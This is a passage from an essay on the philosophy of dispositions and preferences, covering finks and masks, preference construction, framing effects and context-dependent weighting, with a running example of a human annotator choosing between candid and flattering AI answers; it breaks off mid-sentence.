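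Lewis also describes a glass that has one causal basis for fragility, loses it when struck, and gains another in time to break. The glass is fragile throughout, but its breaking doesn't manifest the fragility it had before the blow. Similarly, an annotator who dislikes gushing prose might set that dislike aside when asked for reasons, deliberate, and choose candour on other grounds. The annotator's mark would agree with the earlier preference even though the dislike played no part in it. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a question left the annotator's attitudes unchanged.

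The repaired analysis fails for masks. A packed glass keeps its molecular structure when someone strikes it but doesn't break, so the analysis wrongly implies that it wasn't disposed to break. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that the repair works for finks and fails for masks. Lewis preferred to describe the trigger more carefully. For example, a poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it *without its antidote*. He suspected that the choice between this description and talk of masks made no substantive difference.

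The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fits badly with Lewis's treatment of the sorcerer. An unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. If dispositions are intrinsic, the packed glass must also have that disposition, not just the more complicated one that mentions packing.

Rewriting the trigger is also difficult in practice. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* takes up Stephen Mumford's point that infinitely many things could mask a disposition, so nobody could finish listing them. Mumford suggested requiring "ideal conditions" instead, but under ideal conditions for breaking, even a sheet of paper would break, and paper isn't fragile. A developer who tries to define the annotator's preference will have the same problem. The annotator favours candour when not hurried, not tired, not sorry for the writer, and so on. If the developer ends the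 list with "and when nothing prevents it", no mark could count against the claim.

### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, give up the search for a single conditional that matches each disposition. One reason is the case of a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. If it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it. The conditional "if it were dropped in exactly this way, it would break" is true of the block, but the block isn't fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass is still fragile even if it would survive one particular drop.

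They propose that a thing is disposed to give response R to trigger T if and only if it would give R in a suitable proportion of T-cases. A T-case is a specific way for the trigger to occur, such as a drop from one metre onto a floor of a certain hardness. The packed glass counts as fragile because it would break in many other drops. The proposal also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, which an all-or-nothing conditional can't explain, and it covers dispositions with no particular trigger, such as being talkative.

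Suppose the annotator favours the candid answer in 9 of 10 unhurried comparisons and in 3 of 10 hurried ones. If the two kinds count equally, the proportion is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

If four fifths of the comparisons are hurried, it is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

If a share *h* of the comparisons is hurried, the proportion in which the annotator picks the candid answer is 0.9 − 0.6*h*, which falls below one half once *h* passes two thirds, even though the annotator is the same person throughout. A second annotator who picked the candid answer half the time, hurried or not, would count as less disposed to favour it than the first when *h* is below two thirds, and more disposed when *h* is above that.

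So someone has to choose how to weight the cases. Manley and Wasserman count possible cases as well as actual ones, so a manager who shortens the deadlines doesn't automatically change the annotator's dispositions. That is the right result if dispositions are intrinsic. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the weights are supposed to depend on several things, including how close a case is to actual circumstances. Shortening the deadlines could then change the annotator's dispositions after all, because it changes which cases are close. It is also not obvious how to compare proportions when there are infinitely many possible cases.

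The threshold is just as uncertain. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter asks what a suitable proportion is suitable *for*. Manley and Wasserman allow that Fred may be disposed to become violent in the evening if he would do so on about a third of evenings. Vetter suggests that a typical fragile object might break in 70% of drops. If the relevant cases include every situation a glass could be in, and in most of them it is safe in a cupboard, the figure may be under 1%. She worries that if the proportion can be almost anything, we learn very little from it.

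For a preference, the threshold must at least be above one half. If the annotator must mark one of the two answers, a proportion of 0.42 for the candid answer means 0.58 for the flattering one. With Fred's threshold, the annotator would be disposed to favour each answer over the other, which a strict preference rules out. The weights still matter, because a threshold just above one half gives a preference for candour when the candid answer's proportion is 0.60 and for flattery when it is 0.42.

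These figures also depend on how one counts cases that involve chance. If every unhurried comparison has a one-in-ten chance of a flattering mark, then strictly none of them is a case where the annotator *would* mark the candid answer, so none counts. Manley and Wasserman suggest saying "would probably" instead. Then every unhurried comparison counts and no hurried one does, so with only these two kinds the proportions become 0.50 and 0.20. Vetter prefers to count individual possible occasions, each specified in every detail, so that the annotator either marks the candid answer or doesn't. This is simpler, and it gives the 0.60 and 0.42 above.

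Turyn observes that the proposal doesn't separate masks from bad luck. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. The annotator's one flattering mark in ten unhurried comparisons may also be due to chance. Turyn defines a mask as something that makes the response less frequent or weaker than it would otherwise be, while leaving the causal basis of the disposition in place. Bubble wrap that cuts a glass's chance of breaking from 50% to 20% is a mask even when the glass breaks. Haste that cuts candid marks from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10 would also be a mask, as would haste that changed "much better" to "slightly better" on the developer's form.

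The annotator marks the flattering answer in 7 of 10 hurried comparisons and only 1 of 10 unhurried ones. However, this could also mean that the annotator prefers flattery and that having time to think masks the preference. Turyn's definition can't rule this out, because it applies only once we know which disposition the annotator has. Anyone who calls haste the mask is claiming that the annotator has a lasting causal basis for favouring candour, that haste stops this basis from working, and that the annotator has no comparable basis for favouring flattery.

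### Whether a mask can lie inside the person

The packing material and the sorcerer are outside the glass, but most things that might mask a preference, including habits, biases and a soft spot for beginners, are inside the person who has it. Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a thing can fink or mask that thing's own dispositions.

Choi argues that a disposition can't have an intrinsic fink, meaning a property of the object itself that would remove the disposition as soon as it was tested. He asks us to imagine an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and a further intrinsic property that would destroy this structure at the first blow. In his view the object isn't fragile. He says a shape can have an intrinsic fink, since a triangle that would turn itself into a rectangle as soon as anyone began to count its corners is still a triangle until then. Handfield also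 develops the idea that dispositions can't have intrinsic finks in *Unfinkable dispositions*.

Lewis disagrees. He accepts that a glass can have one intrinsic property that disposes it to break when struck and another that disposes it not to break, by removing the first property when the glass is struck. Kittle (2015) recounts Randolph Clarke's example of a strong man who acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Clarke thinks the man is still strong until he touches one. Choi's supporters can reply that a man who could never lift anything heavy isn't strong, and intuition alone seems unlikely to settle this.

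In *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), Ashwell argues more generally that anyone who believes in finks and masks should accept intrinsic ones, and so should anyone who thinks that typical dispositions are intrinsic. A variation on the annotator example shows how rejecting intrinsic masks could conflict with the view that typical dispositions are intrinsic. Suppose that politeness would always keep the annotator from marking the candid answer, and that this is enough to show the annotator has no disposition to mark it. Now suppose a colleague stands ready to say "be honest" whenever a comparison comes up, and the annotator would then mark the candid answer. If that is enough to give the annotator the disposition, the annotator has gained it through the colleague's presence, without any intrinsic change.

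Turyn reports another reply by Choi to apparent cases of intrinsic masks. When a footballer called Randy drops the ball on his way to score, Choi holds that nothing inside him masked an ability to score every time, because he only had a disposition to score some of the time. Turyn accepts this for Randy but not for someone who is drunk, since intoxication is an intrinsic state that interferes with abilities the person keeps. On Choi's view, the annotator would have no hidden preference behind the hurried marks, only a disposition to mark the candid answer with a certain probability. That fits a random scatter of marks better than it fits a drop from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10 every time the annotator is rushed.

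The argument closest to the case of habits and biases concerns what makes it true that someone is following the rule for addition, and not another rule that agrees with it on every sum they have done. In *Dispositions, rules, and finks* (2007), Toby Handfield and Bird reject the answer that the person is disposed to add and that fatigue or carelessness sometimes masks this disposition. They argue that at least some of the interfering dispositions can't count as masks, because they are intrinsic to the person and relatively permanent.

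If they are right, how long an interference lasts matters a great deal. A tight deadline is an external circumstance, and the rushed state of mind it causes passes when the deadline does, so their argument allows haste to be a mask. A lifelong tendency to flatter beginners would not be a mask, because an annotator with that tendency would simply be disposed to favour flattery when the writer is a beginner. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, the article in which Kittle discusses Clarke, looks for a middle position and argues that two features of dispositions explain why some can have intrinsic finks and others can't. This seems more promising than a blanket rule, because a drunk man and a self-destroying glass are such different cases.

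Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, argues that conflicting desires come with conflicting dispositions to act. Someone can want coffee for the taste and want to avoid it for the sake of sleep, and so be disposed both to drink it and to avoid it. An annotator can likewise want to be both honest and kind. But if a preference is a total ranking, as Hausman holds, politeness that leads the annotator to choose the flattering answer is part of their preference, and the wish to be honest is a desire that was outweighed. The only influences within the annotator that could then mask a preference are those that bypass the ranking, such as misreading an answer or clicking out of habit.

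Politeness masks a preference only if "preference" means something narrower, such as the annotator's judgment about which answer is better for the writer. A developer could reasonably want a ranking based on that judgment, but would have to say so before calling a mark given out of politeness a mistake.

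## Does a framing effect show that there is no preference?

Politeness can hide a preference only if the annotator has one. When people's choices change with the wording of a question, some theorists draw a simpler conclusion, that these people had no preference between the options until someone asked. In full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Anyone who prefers x to y would choose x over y however someone presented the same two options.
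2. The experimenter presented the same two options each time.
3. People chose x under one presentation and y under the other.
4. So these people have no preference between x and y.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because a person whose choice changes fails the test for preferring x and also fails it for preferring y. The person might still be indifferent between x and y, but people don't seem to treat such options as equally good. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic describes his earlier experiments, in which people adjusted pairs of options until the two seemed equally good. One pair was two baseball players who differed in batting average and number of home runs. When the same people later chose between the matched options, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important feature, such as the player with the higher batting average, rather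 than choosing at random.

### The case for constructed preferences

Slovic uses a story from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires to distinguish three views of values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, and people might likewise have values that they report imperfectly, like a body temperature. The second calls pitches as they are, and people might simply know their values, as they know the multiplication table. The third says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence favours this third view, that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it.

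He has in mind decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a house or a surgical treatment. People facing such a decision work out an answer rather than look it up on a mental list. They may start from one number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, ignore whatever the options share, or bring in a new consideration that favours one option. Which of these they do depends partly on the question, so the resulting preference does too.

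The theory also predicts the direction in which people will be inconsistent. People pricing a bet appear to start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it imprecisely for the odds. People choosing between bets give the odds more weight. Reversals should therefore be less common when the prizes aren't money. Slovic reports that they fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two. Reversals should also occur without gambling, as long as the options pay different amounts. In choices such as $1,600 in eighteen months against $2,500 in five years, participants took the earlier payment 74% of the time but put the higher price on the later one 75% of the time.

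Public decisions follow a similar pattern. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied that choice.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic likened choosing between options to putting two objects on a pan balance, and pricing or matching to weighing each object on a sliding scale. The two ways of weighing give the same result because objects have weights. Choosing often gives a different result from pricing or matching, as we should expect if people have nothing that corresponds to a weight.

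In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the reversals disappear with a series of experiments designed around thirteen possible objections, including that psychologists had run the earlier studies and might have led participants to behave oddly. The reversals persisted. According to Slovic, they eventually vanished in market experiments where participants repeated the task, received feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Practice may uncover a preference people had all along, or people may build a consistent one when inconsistency becomes expensive.

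Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), in *Behavioral Decision Research*, treat the construction of preferences as a general feature of judgment and choice. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, trace it to people's limited capacity to process information. They argue that consumers often have no well-defined preference, so they construct one with a strategy that suits the task. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) attributes to this school the stronger view that it is doubtful preferences exist at all. But Slovic, and Bettman and his co-authors, say only that people *often* construct their preferences, which is compatible with people already having some.

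In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people who answer survey questions about public issues have no opinion on them. When interviewed again two years later, these people answer as though they had tossed a coin each time. Such answers are called non-attitudes, and annotators who compare AI answers may give them too.

Non-attitudes can't explain a framing effect by themselves. People who answered at random would split about evenly under either wording, whereas in the disease problem the majority favoured the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. To explain that difference, we would have to add that people without an opinion take their cue from the question, which brings the theory close to Slovic's.

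Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, tried to observe preferences being constructed. Eighty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, rated possible features of a job, such as a private office or a long commute. After a short unrelated task, they chose between two job offers. One offered a short commute and a private office, and the other a higher salary and more holiday. The experimenters placed one job in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and swapped the locations for half the students. Most students took the job in the lively area. When they rated the features again, they rated those of the chosen job higher and those of the rejected job lower than they had at the start, even though a lively location is no reason to value a private office more.

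In a second experiment, with another 80 students, the researchers removed the difference in location and told the students to put off deciding, because a larger company might buy one of the employers and eliminate its new jobs. Students who went on to choose the better-paid job had already shifted their ratings towards it before they made a final decision, while the other students' ratings showed no reliable shift at that stage.

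These results show that people change their evaluations while they decide, but the students already had evaluations before they began deciding. In the second experiment, the two groups' ratings differed before anyone had seen an offer, and the difference matched their later choices.

If people construct their preferences, asking for a preference helps to create it. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring preferences to architecture, which builds something, rather than archaeology, which uncovers what is already there. They offer a "building code" for measuring preferences well. On this view, a developer who asks an annotator for a preference can't check the answer against a preference that existed before the question, but can still judge whether the question led the annotator to consider what mattered.

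### Where pricing reversals come from

A person might choose one bet but put a higher price on the other because their preferences are circular, or because choosing and pricing don't measure the same thing. Slovic describes how he, Tversky and Kahneman separated these explanations in a 1990 study.

H is the safer bet, with a high chance of winning, and L is the bet with the big prize. C(H) and C(L) are the prices the person puts on them. In the usual reversal, the person chooses H over L, but C(L) is greater than C(H). If the prices were accurate, the person would be indifferent between each bet and its price. The person would then value C(H) as much as H, prefer H to L, value L as much as C(L), and prefer C(L) to C(H). So either the preferences are circular, or the prices don't match the person's choices, or both.

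To find out which, the researchers also had participants choose between each bet and a sum of money, X. They then looked at reversals in which X lay between the two prices, so that C(L) > X > C(H). A person whose prices matched their choices would take L over X, and X over H.

| L or X? | H or X? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| L | X | circular preferences: H over L, L over X, X over H |
| X | X | L priced too high |
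| L | H | H priced too low |
| X | H | L priced too high and H too low |

Reversals occurred at the usual rate of 40% to 50%. Only 10% of them involved circular preferences, and in the other 90% the prices did not match the choices. Nearly two thirds of the reversals happened because people priced L too high.

When people reversed, their choices among the two bets and the sum of money fitted a single ranking in nine cases out of ten. They were not choosing at random, because tossing a coin for each of the two extra choices would have put about a quarter of the cases in each row of the table.

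This makes the study weak evidence for the absence of preferences, since anyone who believes in stable preferences could say that choices reveal the ranking and prices distort it. Slovic warns against that inference because a price is "too high" only relative to a choice, and the choice need not express a true preference either. A person could choose consistently just by applying the same rule every time, such as giving most weight to the odds.

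### What a choice of words tells the listener

All of this assumes that the experimenter presented the same options each time. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two descriptions present the same options only if they are true in exactly the same circumstances and are also information-equivalent. Descriptions are information-equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of one over the other. If a listener can infer something relevant, responding differently to the two descriptions need not be irrational.

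For example, people rate ground beef higher when they read that it is "75% lean" than when they read that it is "25% fat". One explanation is that "lean" has better associations than "fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the alternative, that "75% lean" suggests that ground beef is usually less lean, while "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty.

Suppose a shopper wants beef that is leaner than average. The "lean" label leads her to believe the average is 70% lean, and the "fat" label leads her to believe it is 80% lean. She buys the beef when it has the first label but not when it has the second. Her choices differ because her beliefs differ, but in both cases she prefers beef that is leaner than average. On Guala's account of preferences as belief-dependent dispositions, nothing here suggests that she lacks a preference or has changed it.

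Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, uses cases like this to examine the line between what a sentence means and what a hearer infers from its use. Wherever that line falls, the two hearers end up with different beliefs about the beef, which is a problem for the argument against preferences.

Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as the same if the decision maker, on reflection, judges them to be the same. Their test can't detect this kind of difference, because someone comparing the descriptions sees both and so no longer learns anything from a speaker's choice of one. A shopper who sees both labels on one pack will agree that they describe the same beef, but she might have drawn different conclusions from each label alone.

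It is less certain how far this explanation extends. *Even simple framing effects are rational* (Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes, 2022) defends the claim in its title, but the disease problem looks harder to explain than the beef example. The problem states how many people will live or die, and Joe and Leif still found the effect after they ruled out reading "200" as "at least 200". Both programmes are also described in the same way, so if "saved" conveys the speaker's approval, it conveys approval of both and gives the reader no reason to favour the sure one. The question already says that the disease is expected to kill 600 people, so a reader who takes "saved" to imply that everyone would otherwise die learns nothing new.

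Pricing reversals are even harder to explain by a difference in information. Participants could see the odds and payoffs both when they chose between the bets and when they priced them. Asking for a price may draw their attention to the money, but it gives them no new information about what either bet would pay.

The annotator's case is more like the beef. An annotator asked which answer is more useful may infer that the developer wants criticism, but when asked which answer the writer should receive, may infer that the developer is worried about discouraging people. An annotator who wanted to please the developer would then mark different answers, and that preference for pleasing the developer would be the same throughout. But the developer wanted to learn which answer the annotator thought was better, and neither mark would show this.

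### Whether a preference has to survive every presentation

Even if an experimenter manages to present the same options twice, with no difference in what people learn, the argument still depends on its opening claim that anyone who prefers x would choose it under every presentation.

Invariance is plausible as a requirement of rationality. *Framing Effects* describes the usual view that framing effects show human decisions to be incoherent and the economist's rational actor to be unrealistic. But people can break a requirement of rationality without losing the attitudes it governs, just as someone with inconsistent beliefs still has beliefs. Slovic infers that the preferences of people who violate invariance "cannot be represented as maximization of utility". That is a conclusion about economic theory, and these people might still have preferences that don't fit the theory.

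If the claim is instead about what a preference is, it is stronger than the simple conditional analysis, because it requires the right choice however the question is worded, rather than only in response to a particular question. Masks and finks are already counterexamples to the weaker requirement, so we would need a special reason to deny that someone has a preference because one wording kept it from showing.

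A more modest claim is that someone who prefers x would choose it under *most* presentations, in line with Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions. If so, a reversal between two wordings doesn't establish that there is no preference, because the person might choose the same option under nearly all other presentations.

The argument also draws a conclusion about individuals from a difference between groups. Each person in the disease problem saw only one version, so the results imply that some people would switch but don't show which ones. The argument therefore gives us no reason to deny that the rest have a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals avoid this problem because they occurred within individuals.

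People respond to many of these presentations only because they already prefer some things to others. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) give the example of decoys in *The Synthesis of Preference*. Adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people more likely to choose A. This happens only if they already prefer more of the good features to less, because otherwise they wouldn't see the decoy as worse. Similarly, the words "saved" and "die" would hardly influence readers who didn't care whether people lived. The disease problem therefore can't show that readers have no preferences about deaths, only that they may have none between these two programmes.

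It also matters which influences change people's choices. If people relied on whatever happened to be salient, we might expect irrelevant features of a situation to affect them as easily as wording does. According to a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, research on priming once seemed to show this, with claims that holding a hot coffee could change people's judgments. Many of those findings have failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up well. The post concludes that we should no longer treat framing as part of a larger picture in which people's judgments are radically unstable.

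The argument can support the claim that some people have no preference *that holds under every presentation*. To conclude that they have no preference at all, we would have to rule out both a stable preference under each presentation and a single preference beneath both that something was masking.

### The debate over inherent preferences

In 2008 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, who had done well-known work on preference construction, argued that the theory had gone too far. One of his examples was a pillow he liked immediately, although he had been satisfied with how he slept before. He suggested that he had been disposed to like such a pillow before he encountered one. He called such dispositions inherent preferences and described them as residing in a person "over an extended period, even before being tested".

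Simonson accepted that people construct preferences but argued that the experiments exaggerated how much they do. People find it hard to judge a feature on its own, so they rely on any comparison that is easy to make. Researchers had often used unusual tasks that encouraged this and then drawn sweeping conclusions from the results. He expected inherent preferences to matter most when people actually experience something, because they then rely less on the comparisons available in a description.

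Bettman, Luce and Payne replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that theories of construction had never ruled out stable preferences. Their earlier work supports this. In a 1998 passage quoted by Kivetz and colleagues, they wrote that people have firm and stable preferences for some objects. In the reply, they also objected that Simonson had not made clear what an inherent preference is. In their view, researchers would do better to study the conditions under which preferences become stable.

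Experience is one such condition. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) say that most researchers hold a middle position, that people construct their preferences when they are new to something. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) studied how stable constructed preferences are, and their title, *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, suggests that these preferences are short-lived. But *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports that decoys changed how much weight people learned to give to different features, and that this change carried over into a later task. So an annotator giving the same answer a month later doesn't show that the preference existed before the first question.

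Bettman, Luce and Payne also questioned whether experience reveals inherent preferences as well as Simonson supposed. Construction can affect both how much people expect to enjoy something and how much they actually enjoy it. If an expensive label makes a wine taste better, tasting it won't reveal what the drinker would have thought of the wine without the label.

Kivetz and colleagues largely took Simonson's side but wanted to combine the two views. They suggested treating inherent preferences as dispositions towards general qualities such as comfort, speed or sweetness. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already be disposed to like sweet things, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli the first time they taste both. Similarly, someone may always have wanted a faster computer but only work out in the shop how much a faster processor matters compared with more cores. Their preference between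 two particular computers is then partly new, even though the general disposition existed before the choice.

They express the combination with a formula from a 1993 article by Tversky and Simonson:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here V is the overall value that guides the choice of option x from a set of options S. The value v(x) doesn't depend on context, g(x, S) is the contribution of the context, and θ is the weight given to context. Context makes no difference if θ is zero, and only context affects the choice if v is the same for every option.

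The formula also shows why the debate is hard to settle. Let S be the wording of the developer's question, and let θ = 1. The table gives the value of the candid answer minus the value of the flattering one, so the annotator marks the candid answer when the total is positive.

| Account | Difference in v | Difference in g, "more useful" | Difference in g, "should receive" | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
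| Preference for candour, masked by the second wording | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 and −1 |
| No preference apart from the wording | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 and −1 |

Both accounts predict a mark for the candid answer under the first wording and for the flattering answer under the second, so the developer could fit either account to the data perfectly.

Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is currently difficult to test whether a particular choice came from an inherent preference or a constructed one, and that people may construct a seemingly stable preference afresh each time they face the same context. They argue that a new approach shouldn't have to meet the same standards of precision and falsifiability as an old one. That may be a good reason to keep working on the idea, but it is not evidence that inherent preferences explain any given choice.

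Simonson tried to clarify the idea in his rejoinder, *Regarding inherent preferences*. He says that how much someone will like licorice or chilli peppers is largely settled before they try them, though context may mask the disposition. Such a dormant preference is not a stored attitude, conscious or otherwise, and it can change while dormant because the components that determine it can change.

This answers part of the objection that the notion is unclear. The pillow did not have to match an opinion about pillows that Simonson already held. But it also gives the theory more ways to fit any result. If someone who seemed certain to like licorice dislikes it, something may have masked the preference, or the preference may have changed before the first taste. Simonson recognises that falsifiability is an issue and discusses it at the end of the rejoinder.

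Simonson accepted that context often shapes what people choose, and Bettman, Luce and Payne accepted that some preferences are stable. They could still disagree about an annotator who values both honesty and encouragement but has never considered which matters more when responding to a beginner's short story. Simonson could say that the annotator is already disposed to favour one of two answers, because those values largely determine how the annotator will react to them. Bettman, Luce and Payne could say that the annotator has values but not yet a preference between the answers, and that the question helps determine how those values combine to form one. If the annotator's values would lead to the same answer under any reasonable wording, Simonson's description seems better. If the result depends on the wording, the annotator's values may be stable and still not give the developer a single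 ranking of the two answers to discover.

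## Preferences that depend on context

If the annotator's ranking of the two answers depends on the wording, it may do so in the same way every time. Litmus paper turns red in acid and blue in alkali, but this doesn't mean that it has no disposition to change colour, or that it is really disposed to turn red and alkali hides this.

A context-relative preference has the same structure. It is a function that assigns each context a ranking of the options, and an ordinary preference is the special case in which every context gets the same ranking. If the annotator has a context-relative preference and the two wordings are its contexts, both marks manifest that preference and neither is a mistake. Manley and Wasserman's proportion would average over the two contexts, whereas this view treats the ranking in each context separately.

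Someone who thinks that people construct their preferences can accept most of this, since the annotator might work out each ranking on the spot. The dispositional view adds that the annotator would work it out the same way next time in the same context. A different ranking is therefore evidence against the preference only if the context is the same.

Personality psychologists have found patterns of this kind, which Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda described as "if–then" patterns in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995). Much of their evidence came from a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, where observers recorded each child's behaviour for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They noted how the child reacted when another child teased them or made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. After adjusting for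 how children at the camp usually behaved in each of these five situations, the researchers found that a child's pattern on one set of occasions tended to match the same child's pattern on another. Two children could be equally aggressive on average, yet one might become aggressive when adults warned them and the other when other children approached them. The study measured reactions, not choices between options, so it supports the general idea of stable context-dependence more than any claim about annotators.

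### Weights that change with the question

A list of contexts and choices doesn't explain why the choices differ. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, suggested that people see the same features in the options each time but weight them differently in different tasks. In a simple version with two features, the value of option x in context c is

V(x, c) = w(c) a(x) + (1 − w(c)) b(x)

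Here a(x) and b(x) are option x's scores on the two features, and w(c) is the weight of the first feature in context c. Only the weight changes with context.

Suppose the annotator judges answers by accuracy and warmth, each out of 10. The candid answer scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and the flattering answer scores 6 and 8. The annotator gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 when asked which answer is more useful, and 0.4 when asked which one the writer should receive.

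| Weight on accuracy | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6 | candid |
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.0 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 | flattering |

If the annotator gives accuracy a weight of w, the candid answer is worth 4 + 5w and the flattering answer is worth 8 − 2w. These are equal when w = 4/7, or about 0.57, so the annotator marks the candid answer when w is higher and the flattering one when w is lower.

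The two marks show only that one weight is above 4/7 and the other is below it. Further comparisons can narrow this down. Suppose a blunt comment on a business plan scores 8 on accuracy and 5 on the other feature, while a gentle comment scores 7 and 9. The blunt comment wins only if the weight on accuracy is above 0.8. An annotator with a weight of 0.7 would therefore choose the candid answer about the story and the gentle comment about the plan, under the same wording. No weight between 0 and 1 would make the annotator choose an answer that was worse on both features.

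Gold and List describe two hypotheses about why the weight people give a feature depends on the question. On the *scale compatibility* hypothesis, people always reason in the same way, but they give a feature more weight when it resembles the answer they have to give, as a cash prize resembles a price. On the *strategy compatibility* hypothesis, the task changes how they reason. When choosing, they go by the most important feature and use the others only to break ties, but when pricing or matching, they trade the features off against each other.

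In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) had people compare options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. The option that was better on the more important attribute did best when people chose between the options or judged how strongly they preferred one. It did worst when they matched the options or gave them a monetary value, and fell in between when they rated them on a scale. Fischer and Hawkins took these results as evidence that people change strategy between tasks.

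The two hypotheses can lead to different marks. If accuracy is the more important feature, an annotator who goes by it alone would choose the blunt comment on the business plan, because it scores 8 to 7 on accuracy and the annotator ignores the large difference in warmth. The weight of 0.7 would then be the wrong description of the annotator, even though it gives the right mark for the short story. In a rival theory of preference reversals, the change is in how people combine prizes and chances. They value each in the same way throughout, but add the two when rating a bet and multiply them when pricing it.

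### Properties that come into view

In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), Dietrich and List also look for something that stays fixed when preferences change, but they use no numerical weights. In their model, a person forming a preference attends to only some properties of the options. These properties are *motivationally salient*, and together they make up the person's *motivational state*. The stable element is a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties. A person in a given state prefers x to y if the weighing relation ranks x's salient properties above y's.

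Their example has four cakes, which may or may not be sweet and may or may not be healthy. The weighing relation puts sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. This produces a different preference in each state:

| Salient properties | Preference |
|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | sweet healthy cake, then unsweet healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then unsweet unhealthy |
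| Sweet only | either sweet cake over either unsweet one |
| Healthy only | either healthy cake over either unhealthy one |
| Neither | indifferent between all four |

The preference between the sweet unhealthy cake and the unsweet healthy one reverses between the second row and the third, although the weighing relation is the same. Dietrich and List suggest that the least demanding way to understand this relation is as a disposition. On this reading, someone who ranks one combination of properties above another is disposed to prefer options whose salient properties form the first combination over those whose salient properties form the second.

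They show that a person's preferences have this structure if two conditions hold. The person is indifferent between options with the same salient properties, and their preference between two options doesn't change when a property that neither option has becomes salient. The proof also assumes that if two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing only the properties they share. Without that assumption, a property could count in an option's favour in one state and against it in another, even if both conditions held.

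The same weighing relation can also lead to opposite behaviour in games. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player ranks outcomes by the total of the payoffs they notice. A player who notices only their own payoff prefers to defect, whatever the other player does. A player who notices both payoffs prefers to cooperate, because cooperating gives a total of 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the other player defects.

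Suppose the relevant properties for the annotator are pointing out faults, which only the candid answer does, and giving encouragement, which only the flattering answer does. The annotator prefers an answer with either property to one with neither. If the first wording makes only faults salient and the second makes only encouragement salient, the annotator will prefer the candid answer under the first wording and the flattering answer under the second.

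We cannot infer from either mark which answer the annotator would favour with both properties in view. If the annotator can attend to both at once, the weighing relation determines which answer they would favour, and there is an overall ranking that neither question revealed. If the annotator never can, the relation need not rank the two properties against each other. Dietrich and List note that a person's preferences determine the weighing relation only for combinations of properties that can compete with each other in some possible state.

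Dietrich and List's *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016) distinguishes two ways in which choices can depend on context. The salient properties may change, as in the cake example, or they may include some that relate an option to its context. Amartya Sen's polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one. The guest may attend to the same thing both times, whether taking the apple would leave none for anybody else, but that is true only of the last apple. Similarly, an annotator who always cares whether an answer would crush the writer might choose the candid answer for a professional and the flattering one for a beginner. This annotator's preferences would be no less stable than the guest's.

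Dietrich and List argue that new information can't explain all such changes in preference. An economist might say that a person has fixed preferences over very detailed outcomes and merely learns which outcomes an option is likely to bring. But people don't normally unlearn something when the context changes back, so repeated switching is hard to explain this way. Dietrich and List also describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. He already has all the information he needs about wine, and he is planning around how he knows his preferences depend on where he is.

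### The order of considerations

Gold and List trace framing effects to the order in which a person considers claims. In their model, a person decides whether one option is better than another by first considering some background claims, one at a time. For each claim, the person has an *initial disposition* to accept it or not when considering it in isolation. If what they have already accepted logically settles the next claim, they judge it accordingly, even against their initial disposition. Otherwise they follow the initial disposition.

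In the disease problem, the two wordings could lead the same person along different paths:

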